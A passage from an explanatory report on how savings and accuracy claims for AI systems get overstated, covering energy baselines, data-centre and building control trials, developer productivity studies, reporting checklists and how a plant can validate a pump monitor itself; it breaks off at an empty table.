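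FEMP's 2010 *O&M Best Practices Guide, Release 3.0* also gives a smaller estimate, that predictive maintenance can cost 8% to 12% less than preventive maintenance. ASHE's *Benefits of Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, a web page for hospital engineers, repeats this estimate and cites the guide.

Reliamag, a trade site, compared that edition with the two before it, the first of which was PNNL's *O&M Best Practices* from 2002. The dollar figures were the same in all three, and the only reference for them was a 2001 article in a pump trade publication. The first two editions called the comparison a case study, but the third dropped those words. The guide also cited unnamed studies for a 12% to 18% saving from preventive maintenance over running equipment to failure.

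The savings estimate of 8% to 12% cannot come from the dollar figures, which imply savings of 31%. The estimate traces back to a government guide, but not to a trial whose machines and costs a plant could compare with its own. It also predates today's machine-learning monitors, so it is weak evidence of how much one would save.

Reliamag recommends a survey by two NIST researchers that received 71 usable responses from manufacturers. The half that relied more on repairs after breakdowns lost 10.4% of planned production time to unplanned stoppages, compared with 4.9% for the other half. But the second group spent 81.7% more on maintenance relative to its sales, so less downtime does not necessarily mean a smaller maintenance bill. The researchers called such comparisons anecdotal because the groups were small, and the plants may also have differed in other ways.

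### Adjusting an energy baseline for weather and load

Energy savings are easier to check because meters record consumption and the industry has rules for estimating the baseline. One set is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), published by the Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO). EVO's *IPMVP Generally Accepted Principles* (2018) gives the basic equation:

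savings = (baseline-period energy − reporting-period energy) ± adjustments

The reporting period comes after installation. The adjustments usually restate the earlier energy use as it would have been under the later conditions, which EVO calls the adjusted baseline. EVO's *M&V Focus Issue #2* (2018) separates routine adjustments, mostly for weather, from non-routine ones for changes such as closing part of a building.

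Suppose a factory's cooling system used 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the year before an AI controller arrived and 800 MWh in the year after. The apparent saving is 20%, but the second year was cooler and the factory produced less. From the first year's data, an analyst estimates that yearly cooling energy in MWh is

200 + 0.5 × degree-days + 0.3 × tonnes produced

Degree-days add up how far each day's temperature was above a set level. The first year had 1,000 degree-days and 1,000 tonnes of production, which gives 1,000 MWh. The second year had 800 degree-days and 900 tonnes, so the old controller would have used about 870 MWh. The saving is now 70 MWh, or 8%. If the factory also closed a wing that used 30 MWh a year for cooling, the baseline falls to 840 MWh and the saving to 40 MWh, or just under 5%.

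If the analyst's formula is typically wrong by 5%, or 42 MWh, its error is as large as the saving. LBNL's *Site-Level NMEC Guidance for Program M&V Plans* (2020), written for metered efficiency programmes in California, therefore covers how well the model fits, how uncertain it is and whether the baseline data span the relevant conditions. EVO advises that a baseline for a whole building typically needs a full year of monthly data.

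Independent checks sometimes confirm all of an expected saving. Before the final payment on one energy contract, an analyst examined the facility's 15-minute meter readings on behalf of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The best estimate was a saving of about 570,000 kilowatt-hours, or 22%, slightly more than the 546,000 expected. The contract does not appear to have involved AI, but an operator could check an AI controller's savings the same way.

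### Google's cooling systems

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported on a system from DeepMind, Google's AI company, that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres. The 40% applied only to the energy used for cooling.

They also reported a 15% reduction in overhead, which is the energy a data centre uses for anything other than computing. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total energy divided by computing energy, so a site with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing. Cutting that overhead by 15% saves 1.8 of the 112 units, or 1.6% of the site's energy. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) nevertheless reported a 15% cut in overall energy use.

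Evans and Gao tested the system at a live data centre and showed a graph of a typical day on which staff turned the recommendations on and off. The period with them off provides a measured baseline under similar weather, but one day cannot show the saving over a year. They described the result both as "up to 40 percent" and as a consistent 40%.

Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a version that controlled the equipment directly in several data centres. It had improved efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later, within limits that DeepMind had kept narrow for safety. The baseline was historical performance, measured as energy per unit of cooling. This measure accounts for how much cooling the servers need but not, by itself, for the weather, and cooling takes less energy when the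 air outside is cold.

A later trial, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), had a much stronger design. It tested a related system on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The researchers were from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building-technology company that supplied the conventional controller. At each site, the AI and the conventional controller alternated daily for three months.

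The researchers discarded the first two hours after each changeover, so one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted the differences by how much time the plant spent in each set of conditions. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, while meeting comfort limits about as often as the conventional controller. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so Luo and colleagues think the AI would probably save more at an average plant.

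The trials took place between seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, possibly because equipment near its maximum capacity leaves the controller fewer options. For example, a controller that saved 20% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones would save 15.5% in a test where cool hours account for 70% of energy use, but 9.5% over a year where they account for 30%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad and durable rollout.

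### What building trials tend to overstate

*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on advanced control of heating and cooling in real buildings. Model predictive control plans ahead using a model of the building, which may be a simple physical one. Reinforcement learning finds a control strategy from real or simulated experience. The reviewers judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could make their savings estimates unreliable.

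In some trials, researchers ran the new controller in a real building but simulated the old one to get a baseline. Average savings were higher in these trials than in those with measured baselines, although there were too few for a firm statistical comparison. The reviewers suggest this is because a model's error is often about as large as the 10% to 20% that advanced control typically saves, and because researchers adjusting the model by hand may unconsciously make the old controller look worse.

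Results are further removed from actual use when both controllers are simulated. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018) reports that a learned controller beat a data centre's built-in one by 22% in simulation. This helps researchers compare methods, but it is not a measured saving. At a test facility in Iowa in 2005, predictive control produced cost savings of 17% to 27% in simulation but negligible savings in the experiment itself.

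Reported energy savings averaged 27% in trials covering part of a commercial building and 13% in trials covering whole buildings. Heat moving between rooms probably explains some of the difference. If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heaters use more energy.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out the size of this error. When energy prices change slowly and one controlled area borders one other area, the overstatement as a share of the true saving is

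heat conductance to the neighbouring area / heat conductance to the outdoors

In a simulation of five cold days, heating the controlled quarter of a building cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18%. But heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the whole building saved only $0.62 out of $40.66, or 1.5%. For a room with no outside walls, extra heating elsewhere would cancel the entire apparent saving.

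The error also depends on the electricity tariff. In *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a house for a whole winter with advanced control on the ground floor only. When electricity prices varied by time of day, the ground floor saved $103 but the whole house saved $62, so the ground-floor figure overstated the house's savings by 65%. With a flat price, the savings were $83 and $29, an overstatement of 185%. Under varying prices, much of the saving came from heating the ground floor when electricity was cheap, which draws less heat from upstairs than keeping the ground floor cold. The IPMVP deals with this problem through the measurement boundary, which defines the equipment or area whose energy counts. A boundary around the whole house would have included the extra cost upstairs.

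Short tests also tend to overstate savings. A new controller may let a building cool down during the test, using heat stored in its walls that the old controller must replace after the test ends. In homes, average reported cost savings were 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones, though the comparison included few short tests.

Results also vary between buildings. In one trial in nine houses in Oklahoma and Florida, they ranged from a 13.5% increase in costs to an 87.1% saving. A vendor who published only the best result would give a buyer no warning that costs could rise.

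Khabbazi and colleagues excluded the less reliable designs and gave more weight to longer tests. They still found average cost savings of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. These savings were real but smaller than many headline figures. Only 13 of the 104 papers discussed what the systems cost to install and run, and 9% gave confidence intervals for their savings.

Labour costs can determine whether a project saves money. One team spent 190 engineer-days on a house and estimated that each new house would take another 40. At an assumed $600 a day, those 40 days would cost $24,000. A household that cuts a $2,500 annual heating and cooling bill by 16% saves $400 a year, so it would need 60 years to recover the labour cost. A commercial project took 239 person-days, or about $143,000 at the same rate. In a building with a $400,000 annual energy bill, a 13% saving would recover that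 in under three years, not counting maintenance. Installers would probably need less time with practice, and one commercial trial reported recovering its infrastructure costs within 13 heating months.

### Time savings that users believe in

Vendors of office and programming tools can estimate savings by asking users how much time the tools save them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such estimates in a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

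The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. For work that would cost $1 million without AI, the saving they believed in would be $200,000, but the measured slowdown would add $190,000 to the cost.

In another randomised trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and estimated that three AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%. The confidence interval was wide, and the researchers warned against assuming the same effect with other tools or at other times. The result does not contradict METR's, because the METR developers were working on their own familiar projects.

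The METR trial used tools from early 2025, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so its slowdown does not describe current AI. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks these estimates probably understate the benefit.

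Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part in the trial, possibly also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that make up a fifth of the work and saves 5% of the time on the rest. The total saving is 14%, but if developers submit none of the tasks that benefit most, the trial will measure only 5%. Some developers also worked on other things while AI agents ran, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

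*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers' expectations may therefore help an operator decide where to try AI, even if they are a poor measure of how much it saves.

In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR tentatively doubts that the gains were this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains. Added value can also differ from time saved, since people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped.

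The baseline can change even in a randomised comparison. In a comment quoted by Willison, an author of the 2025 trial pointed out that long experience with AI might make developers worse at working without it. The measured speedup would then rise even if the AI had not improved. An operator that wants a pre-AI baseline should time the job before staff come to depend on the tool.

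## What reporting standards ask a study to state

A reporting standard lists facts that a study should report, such as how the researchers split the data or who paid for the work. Several groups have written standards for studies that test machine-learning systems. Most are voluntary and none deals specifically with machines such as pumps, but together they address most of the causes of overstatement described so far.

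### Checklists for research papers

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that rely on machine learning. Its 19 authors work in fields from computer science to the social and biomedical sciences. Researchers who follow it state which population their claim is about and why their data represent that population. They explain how they split the data, chose the model they report and calculated its uncertainty, and they name settings in which they don't expect the result to hold.

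Under another item, researchers explain why the model could legitimately have each input. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Epic's sepsis model, one of whose inputs was whether staff had prescribed antibiotics. Staff typically prescribe them after diagnosing sepsis, so this input partly revealed the diagnosis the model was supposed to predict.

REFORMS does not formally apply to commercial prediction tools such as the pump monitor. The reason given in the paper is that a company can often check whether its predictions came true, which is a better test than a checklist. This is less convincing for a buyer, because the plant has to decide whether to buy before it has seen any predictions, and a fault that the monitor misses may stay hidden until the pump breaks.

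Medicine has more specialised checklists. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that diagnose a condition or predict an outcome. Its 27 items include how the researchers set any threshold, how the test data differ from the development data, and what role the funders played. Collins and colleagues developed the checklist by surveying 170 people in a first round and 200 in a second, then holding a meeting to vote on disputed items.

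STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which resemble tests of a fault detector. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reflects consultation with more than 240 people and adds or changes 18 items relative to a 2015 checklist. Under the guideline, researchers state whether they fixed the threshold in advance and whether the condition is as common in their data as it will be in use. They also tabulate the test's results against the true conditions, so the plant could work out the true-positive and false-positive rates instead of relying on accuracy.

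A journal can refuse a paper submitted without a completed checklist. Vendors do not submit their brochures to journals, so these checklists bind a vendor only if a customer writes them into a contract.

### Technical standards and test guidance

*Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, applies to classifiers of any kind, including fault detectors. It requires that test samples not overlap with training samples, that developers not use test data to tune a model, and that competing models be tested on the same data.

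A study could meet all three requirements with a segment-wise split, because separate segments of one recording do not overlap. ISO/IEC covers samples from the same source only in a recommendation. Its example is software that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. All of a speaker's samples should be in either the training or the test data, because the software might otherwise recognise the voice. A plant that wants each bearing's samples kept together in the same way should require it in the purchase contract.

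The specification also recommends reporting "channel effects", which are traces that the collection method leaves in the data, such as the electrical interference mentioned earlier. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), will replace the specification and also covers models that predict a number, such as a bearing's remaining life.

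US government guidance focuses on language models and AI agents. In early 2026, NIST invited comments on a voluntary draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). NIST's separate statistical guidance, described earlier, explains how to calculate these intervals.

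In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton University team that measures agent reliability objects that the draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The team wants repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, and it wants claims to specify whether a person will review the system's work.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that builds on NIST's draft. It advises evaluators who adjust a test during an evaluation to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. This would help a reader see how much of a score came from trial and error. The guide does not cover how to interpret the results.

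NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, may be more relevant to a pump monitor. It describes a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own tests, and it covers conventional machine-learning models as well as language models.

### The European duty to declare accuracy

The EU AI Act is the only law among these instruments. It will require providers of high-risk AI systems to make them appropriately accurate and robust. Providers will also have to include in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, how they measured it, and any known circumstances that could affect the accuracy a user can expect.

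These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. But the EU amended the Act, and the changes took effect on July 27, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first.

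The Act will probably not cover an ordinary pump monitor, though it could cover one used as a safety component in a water or gas supply. Even then, the Act itself does not specify whether the declared accuracy must come from tests on pumps absent from the training data. A provider could declare 99% accuracy from a segment-wise split unless the technical standards rule that out.

### A protocol for vibration data

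Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, proposed a procedure for testing bearing monitors at a 2026 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society, a professional body for specialists in machine condition. The paper is the work of three researchers at a Polish university, so it does not have the standing of guidance from the Society. Its main rules are:

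1. Assign whole recordings to training or testing before cutting them into segments.
2. Define in advance what will differ between the two sets, such as the load or the bearing.
3. Tune the model on the training recordings only.
4. Train neural networks with several random seeds, and report the average score and its spread.

The second rule matters because scores depend heavily on what changes. The table gives the researchers' neural-network results as macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged across the types of bearing condition. A perfect score is 1.

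| What differed from training | Dataset | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Load and speed | Case Western | 1.000 |
| Real wear instead of artificial damage | Paderborn | 0.637 |
| Operating condition | Paderborn | 0.537 |
| Larger faults | Case Western | 0.512 |
| Recording set-up | Case Western | 0.363 |
| New bearings | Paderborn | 0.326 |

The procedure keeps recordings separate, but the same bearing can still appear in both the training and test data. The load test splits the data by operating condition, and Knap and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of split can leak a bearing's identity, so the test's perfect score may be inflated.

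The last row has the opposite weakness, because it comes from only four test bearings, one for each condition. The score's standard deviation across three seeds was just 0.008, but that reflects only chance in training the network, and four other bearings could give a very different result.

The best-run effect also still inflates the table's scores somewhat, because each row shows the most successful of four kinds of neural network. When the chosen networks were rerun with three seeds, their average scores were no higher than those of the original single runs, and usually lower. Readers can find these weaknesses because the paper names the bearings, seeds and models.

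### Matching requirements to causes

The next table lists what a study should state to guard against each cause of overstatement. The second column names instruments that at least partly cover each point, and the third shows what they leave out. The entries for STARD-AI follow the wording in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| What to state | Where it appears | What is missing |
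|---|---|---|
| Unit of splitting: segment, recording or machine | REFORMS; ISO/IEC, as a recommendation | A rule that puts each machine on one side only |
| Number of runs, and how the researchers chose the one they report | REFORMS; International Network | An explicit count of all runs and seeds, including discarded ones |
| Base rate and alarm threshold | TRIPOD+AI; STARD-AI | The number of false alarms to expect at the buyer's site |
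| Source of uncertainty that the interval covers | REFORMS, through the method of calculation | A range for the score at a new site |
| Differences between the test and the intended use | REFORMS; TRIPOD+AI; STARD-AI | A comparison with the buyer's own machines |
| Incident definition and exposure | RAVE, for driverless vehicles | An equivalent for workplace safety products |
| Baseline and excluded costs | IPMVP, for energy baselines | An equivalent for maintenance savings |
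| Funding, and who ran the test | TRIPOD+AI; STARD-AI, for funding and commercial interests | A plain statement of whether the vendor chose the test data |
| System version and test date | REFORMS; STARD-AI | A duty to test again after an update |

The medical checklists cover thresholds and funding best, and REFORMS covers leakage in the most detail. A vendor of pump monitors would have to combine them, and would still find no guidance on how to report savings from maintenance.

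None of these reporting standards requires a vendor to publish a test that went badly. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI both include registration, which means recording a study publicly, ideally before it starts. Readers can then notice if the results never appear. But under TRIPOD+AI, researchers who have not registered a study need only say so.

### Rewriting "99% accurate"

Suppose the vendor's 99% came from a test on 1,000 pumps, 20 of them faulty. A statement that covers the table's rows could read:

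> The vendor paid for and ran this test of version 4.1 of its monitor in March 2026. It checked 1,000 pumps once each at three plants that supplied no training data, then opened every pump. At a threshold fixed beforehand, the monitor flagged 19 of 20 pumps with bearing damage (95%; 95% interval 76% to 99%) and 10 of 980 healthy pumps (1.0%; 95% interval 0.6% to 1.9%). The intervals cover chance variation among similar pumps, not differences between plants. The vendor had trained ten versions and chosen this one using data from other pumps. It excluded 12 pumps with faulty sensors. The test did not measure savings, breakdowns or injuries.

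The monitor was right about 989 of the 1,000 pumps, so "99% accurate" was a fair summary. But the plant can now see that the 95% detection rate is based on only 20 faults. If the true rate is 76%, the bottom of the interval, the monitor would miss about five failing pumps in 20 instead of one.

The plant can also check how much the exclusions matter. If three of the 12 excluded pumps had bearing damage that the monitor would have missed, including them would lower its detection rate to 19 of 23 faults, or 83%. A plant with many unreliable sensors might expect a rate closer to 83%.

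This example describes a fairly good test. If the vendor had used a segment-wise split, it could have reported that just as honestly, but no amount of detail would show how accurate the monitor is on new bearings. The accuracy might be 95% or 55%, and finding out would require another test.

For the same reason, Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality. A study can complete all 27 items by accurately describing a bad test, so the plant still needs someone who can tell that a random split of segments is a problem.

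### Whether checklists change what researchers report

Kapoor and colleagues report that only about half of the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%.

The checklist may not account for the whole increase, because researchers may have been sharing more code anyway and there was no comparison group without a checklist. The figures also count whether papers included code and data, not whether the results were correct, so better reporting of this kind would not necessarily reduce inflated scores.

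Audits in medicine show that publishing a checklist does not ensure complete reporting. *TRIPOD+AI* replaced a 2015 version, and Collins and colleagues cite many later reviews in which prediction studies still left out key details. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* likewise concluded that cancer studies needed to report their models better. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, point to evidence that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them. An audit at one point in time doesn't show how much worse reporting would have been without the checklist.

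Critics worry that researchers will fill in the checklists without changing what they do. There is some evidence of this from data sharing, a related area. Kapoor and colleagues describe a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and 93% did not do so when asked. Researchers can also submit an incomplete form. One team left nine of the 48 entries on its STARD-AI checklist blank, including those for funding, commercial interests and the intended sample size. The journal may have collected some of this information separately, but a reader of the form could not tell.

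An editor or buyer can make empty answers easier to catch. Both REFORMS and STARD-AI have space to list the page or section where each answer appears, so a reader can look it up. Journals can also require the data and code before publication instead of accepting a promise to share them later, and some rerun the code themselves. A plant could ask the vendor for its list of test pumps and alarms along with the summary.

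### Burden and commercial secrecy

Checking someone else's results can take a lot of work. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who tried to reproduce every paper in a special issue on predicting children's lives. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had reproduced seven of the 12. A small company could not easily prepare its software for that kind of check with every release.

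Most of the facts in the table are much easier to provide. The vendor already knows which version it tested, who paid and how many pumps it used, and the rewritten claim takes only about 100 words. Repeating a test with new random seeds takes computing time, but often not much. In Knap and colleagues' study, the slowest reported network took about two hours to train on one workstation, so three seeds took about six hours. Finding enough faulty pumps takes far more effort, but a good test needs them whether or not the vendor reports it fully.

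The checklists also allow some flexibility. Kapoor and colleagues leave it to researchers and reviewers to decide which items are relevant. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers can say that they don't know an answer or that an item doesn't apply. Saying so helps readers, who would otherwise have to guess why the information was missing.

Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting their code and their customers' data. TRIPOD+AI allows for this by letting researchers state that a model is proprietary. REFORMS suggests releasing artificial data that imitate the real records, although outsiders could not use them to confirm the original score. Keeping test questions or answers private can also make a test more trustworthy because, as the International Network notes, it reduces the risk that a model has trained on them.

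A competitor could not copy a pump monitor just by knowing that its vendor tested it on 20 faulty pumps, trained ten versions and excluded 12 faulty sensors. If the vendor considers even these facts confidential, it can disclose them to the plant under a non-disclosure agreement. If it refuses, the plant cannot judge how far to trust the vendor's 99% figure.

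## Independent validation before and after deployment

Even a fully reported test covers only the pumps and sites the vendor chose. An operator has to test a monitor on its own machines to find out how well it works on them. The operator can do this in four stages, relying on the monitor a little more at each one.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the plant's past data, held back from the vendor | Detection and false-alarm rates on the plant's own machines | Whether the monitor copes with live data and recent changes |
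| Shadow trial, in which the monitor runs on live data but nobody acts on its alarms | Performance under current conditions, including missing or late readings | How the crew will respond to alarms, and what that saves |
| Limited rollout with a comparison group | The effect on breakdowns and costs | Rare failures, and effects at other plants |
| Continued monitoring | Whether performance is getting worse | Which repaired pumps would have failed, without extra evidence |

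### Past data and shadow trials

Suppose the plant has five years of vibration recordings and repair logs, covering about 100 faults. It can give the vendor the data from some pumps for adjusting the monitor and hold back the rest. The vendor delivers a finished version with a fixed threshold, and the plant runs it on the held-back recordings. The plant should tell the vendor only whether the version passed, so the vendor can't tune later versions to the same pumps.

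Old logs contain mistakes. A pump counts as healthy if nobody recorded a fault, so an alarm that looks false may have correctly detected damage that a technician fixed without logging it. Live data can also arrive late or with gaps that someone later fills in the archived copy.

A shadow trial, which hospitals often call a silent trial, tests the monitor on data as they arrive. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) tested a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions over six months. The model made each prediction when the patient was admitted, and the researchers hid it from clinicians and later compared it with the actual stay. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) used a shadow trial to inform the AI system's settings and safety documents.

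Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of silent trials found large differences in how researchers ran them and what they measured, and a lack of clear guidelines. Before starting a trial, a plant should therefore write down its length, the alarm threshold and the definition of a fault.

The trial also needs a plan for dangerous faults. An engineer outside the maintenance crew could watch the alarms and step in only when a failure might injure someone. The trial record should include each intervention, because no one can tell afterwards whether the pump would have failed without it.

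### How much 20 faults a year can show

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 4,740 trials, and with two, about 6,300. Good systems often fail the 3,000-trial test. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

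For missed faults, only faulty pumps count as trials. At 20 faults a year, 3,000 trials would take 150 years. If the monitor catches all 20 faults in its first year, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 14%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 15%, because it is slightly too high for small samples.)

The next table shows the 95% Wilson interval if the monitor catches 90% of faults.

| Faults | Time needed | Interval for the detection rate |
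|---|---|---|
| 10 | Six months at one plant | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | One year at one plant | 70% to 97% |
| 60 | Three years at one plant | 80% to 95% |
| 100 | Five years at one plant, or one year at five | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | Ten years at one plant, or one year at ten | 85% to 93% |

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. The plant would need five to ten years to collect that many faults, but it can measure the false-alarm rate much sooner because it has 980 healthy pumps.

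Pooling data across plants gives a good estimate of the average detection rate, but each plant may differ from the average. Suppose ten plants have 20 faults each, and their true detection rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The formula used earlier for warehouse injuries can combine one plant's result with the average:

estimate = average + *V*/(*V* + *S*) × (plant's result − average)

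*V* is the variance between the plants' true rates, 8² or 64. *S* is the sampling variance of one plant's result, about 42 here, so the plant's own result gets a weight of 0.6. If the monitor caught 14 of 20 faults (70%) at a plant, the estimated true rate there would be 78%. If the ten-plant average is accurate, pooling reduces the typical error from about 6.5 points to 5.0, as much as having 33 faults at the plant instead of 20 would.

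### A rollout with a comparison group

In a limited rollout, the plant could show the crew the alarms for a randomly chosen half of its pumps and rely on the usual rounds for the other half. Suppose ten pumps break down in the comparison group and four in the alarm group, a reduction of 60%. The calculation used for the warehouse cameras gives a 95% range from 87% fewer breakdowns to 28% more. If five plants pooled their results and had 50 breakdowns in the comparison groups and 20 in the alarm groups, the range would narrow to between 33% and 76% fewer.

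A crew that finds a fault after an alarm may then check similar pumps in the comparison group, which would make the monitor look less useful than it is. Assigning whole plants to each group avoids this but requires more plants.

### Scoring the monitor once the crew acts on alarms

Once a pump has been repaired, the plant can't know whether it would have failed. Suppose that 20 of a plant's 1,000 pumps are faulty, and a monitor flags 18 of them along with ten healthy ones. The crew repairs all 28 and they keep running, while the two missed pumps break down. The monitor's score depends on how the plant counts the 28 repaired pumps, for example as correct warnings or as false alarms.

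| How the plant scores repaired pumps | Share of faults caught | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| As healthy, since they did not break down | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |
| As faulty, since the crew repaired them | 28 of 30 (93%) | 28 of 28 (100%) |
| By their true condition | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |

Leaving out the repaired pumps doesn't help, because the remaining pumps are mostly ones the monitor rated as low risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in hospitals, where clinicians give preventive treatment to patients whom a model rates as high risk. Ignoring those treatments can trigger false warnings that the model is getting worse.

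Repairs prompted by the monitor's warnings can also make an updated version less accurate. A vibration pattern that used to precede failure will now usually precede a repair and months of normal running. If the vendor retrains the monitor on breakdown records from this period, the new version could classify the pattern as harmless.

One remedy is teardown inspection. The crew opens every flagged pump, and someone who has not seen the alarm grades the bearing against a standard fixed beforehand. This shows which alarms were real, although a damaged bearing might still have lasted until the next planned overhaul. It doesn't measure missed faults unless the crew also opens some unflagged pumps. In the example, 972 pumps are unflagged and only two of them are faulty, so opening 50 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding a faulty one. If those 50 had no faults, the upper limit on the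 fault rate among unflagged pumps would still be about 6%, or more than 50 missed faults. It is cheaper to grade every bearing that the crew removes during routine overhauls, though those pumps may be older than average.

Where a breakdown would be cheap and harmless, such as on a pump with a standby, the plant can test the alarms by delaying some repairs. The crew repairs a randomly chosen half of the flagged pumps immediately and watches the others for two weeks, stepping in if vibration passes a set limit. If the delayed pumps rarely get worse, many of the alarms were false or very early. This test is not suitable for pumps whose failure could injure someone or release something dangerous.

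The plant can also keep a permanent comparison group of pumps whose alarms it records but does not show to the crew. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes this for medical risk scores and notes that a randomly chosen group works like a clinical trial, but people in that group lose any benefit from the score. If the plant hid the alarms for 100 pumps, about two would develop a fault each year, of which the monitor would have caught an average of 1.8. At the earlier figure of $40,000 per fault, the plant would give up about $72,000 a year to observe roughly two faults. Ten plants doing the same would observe roughly 20 faults a year between them.

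Sometimes a comparison group already exists. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) gives the example of patients whose doctor chose not to use a risk score. In industry, the group could be a sister plant that has not yet installed the monitor, if its pumps and maintenance are similar. Unrepaired pumps at the monitored plant are not a valid comparison group, because the monitor's alarms influenced which pumps the crew repaired.

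### Monitoring and a rule for withdrawal

Before installing a monitor, a plant can agree on a rule for withdrawing it, such as if it misses at least five of the year's 20 faults. If the plant waits until performance looks bad to discuss what to do, it may keep finding reasons to continue. The table shows how often two such rules would trigger.

| True detection rate | Withdraw at four or more misses | Withdraw at five or more misses |
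|---|---|---|
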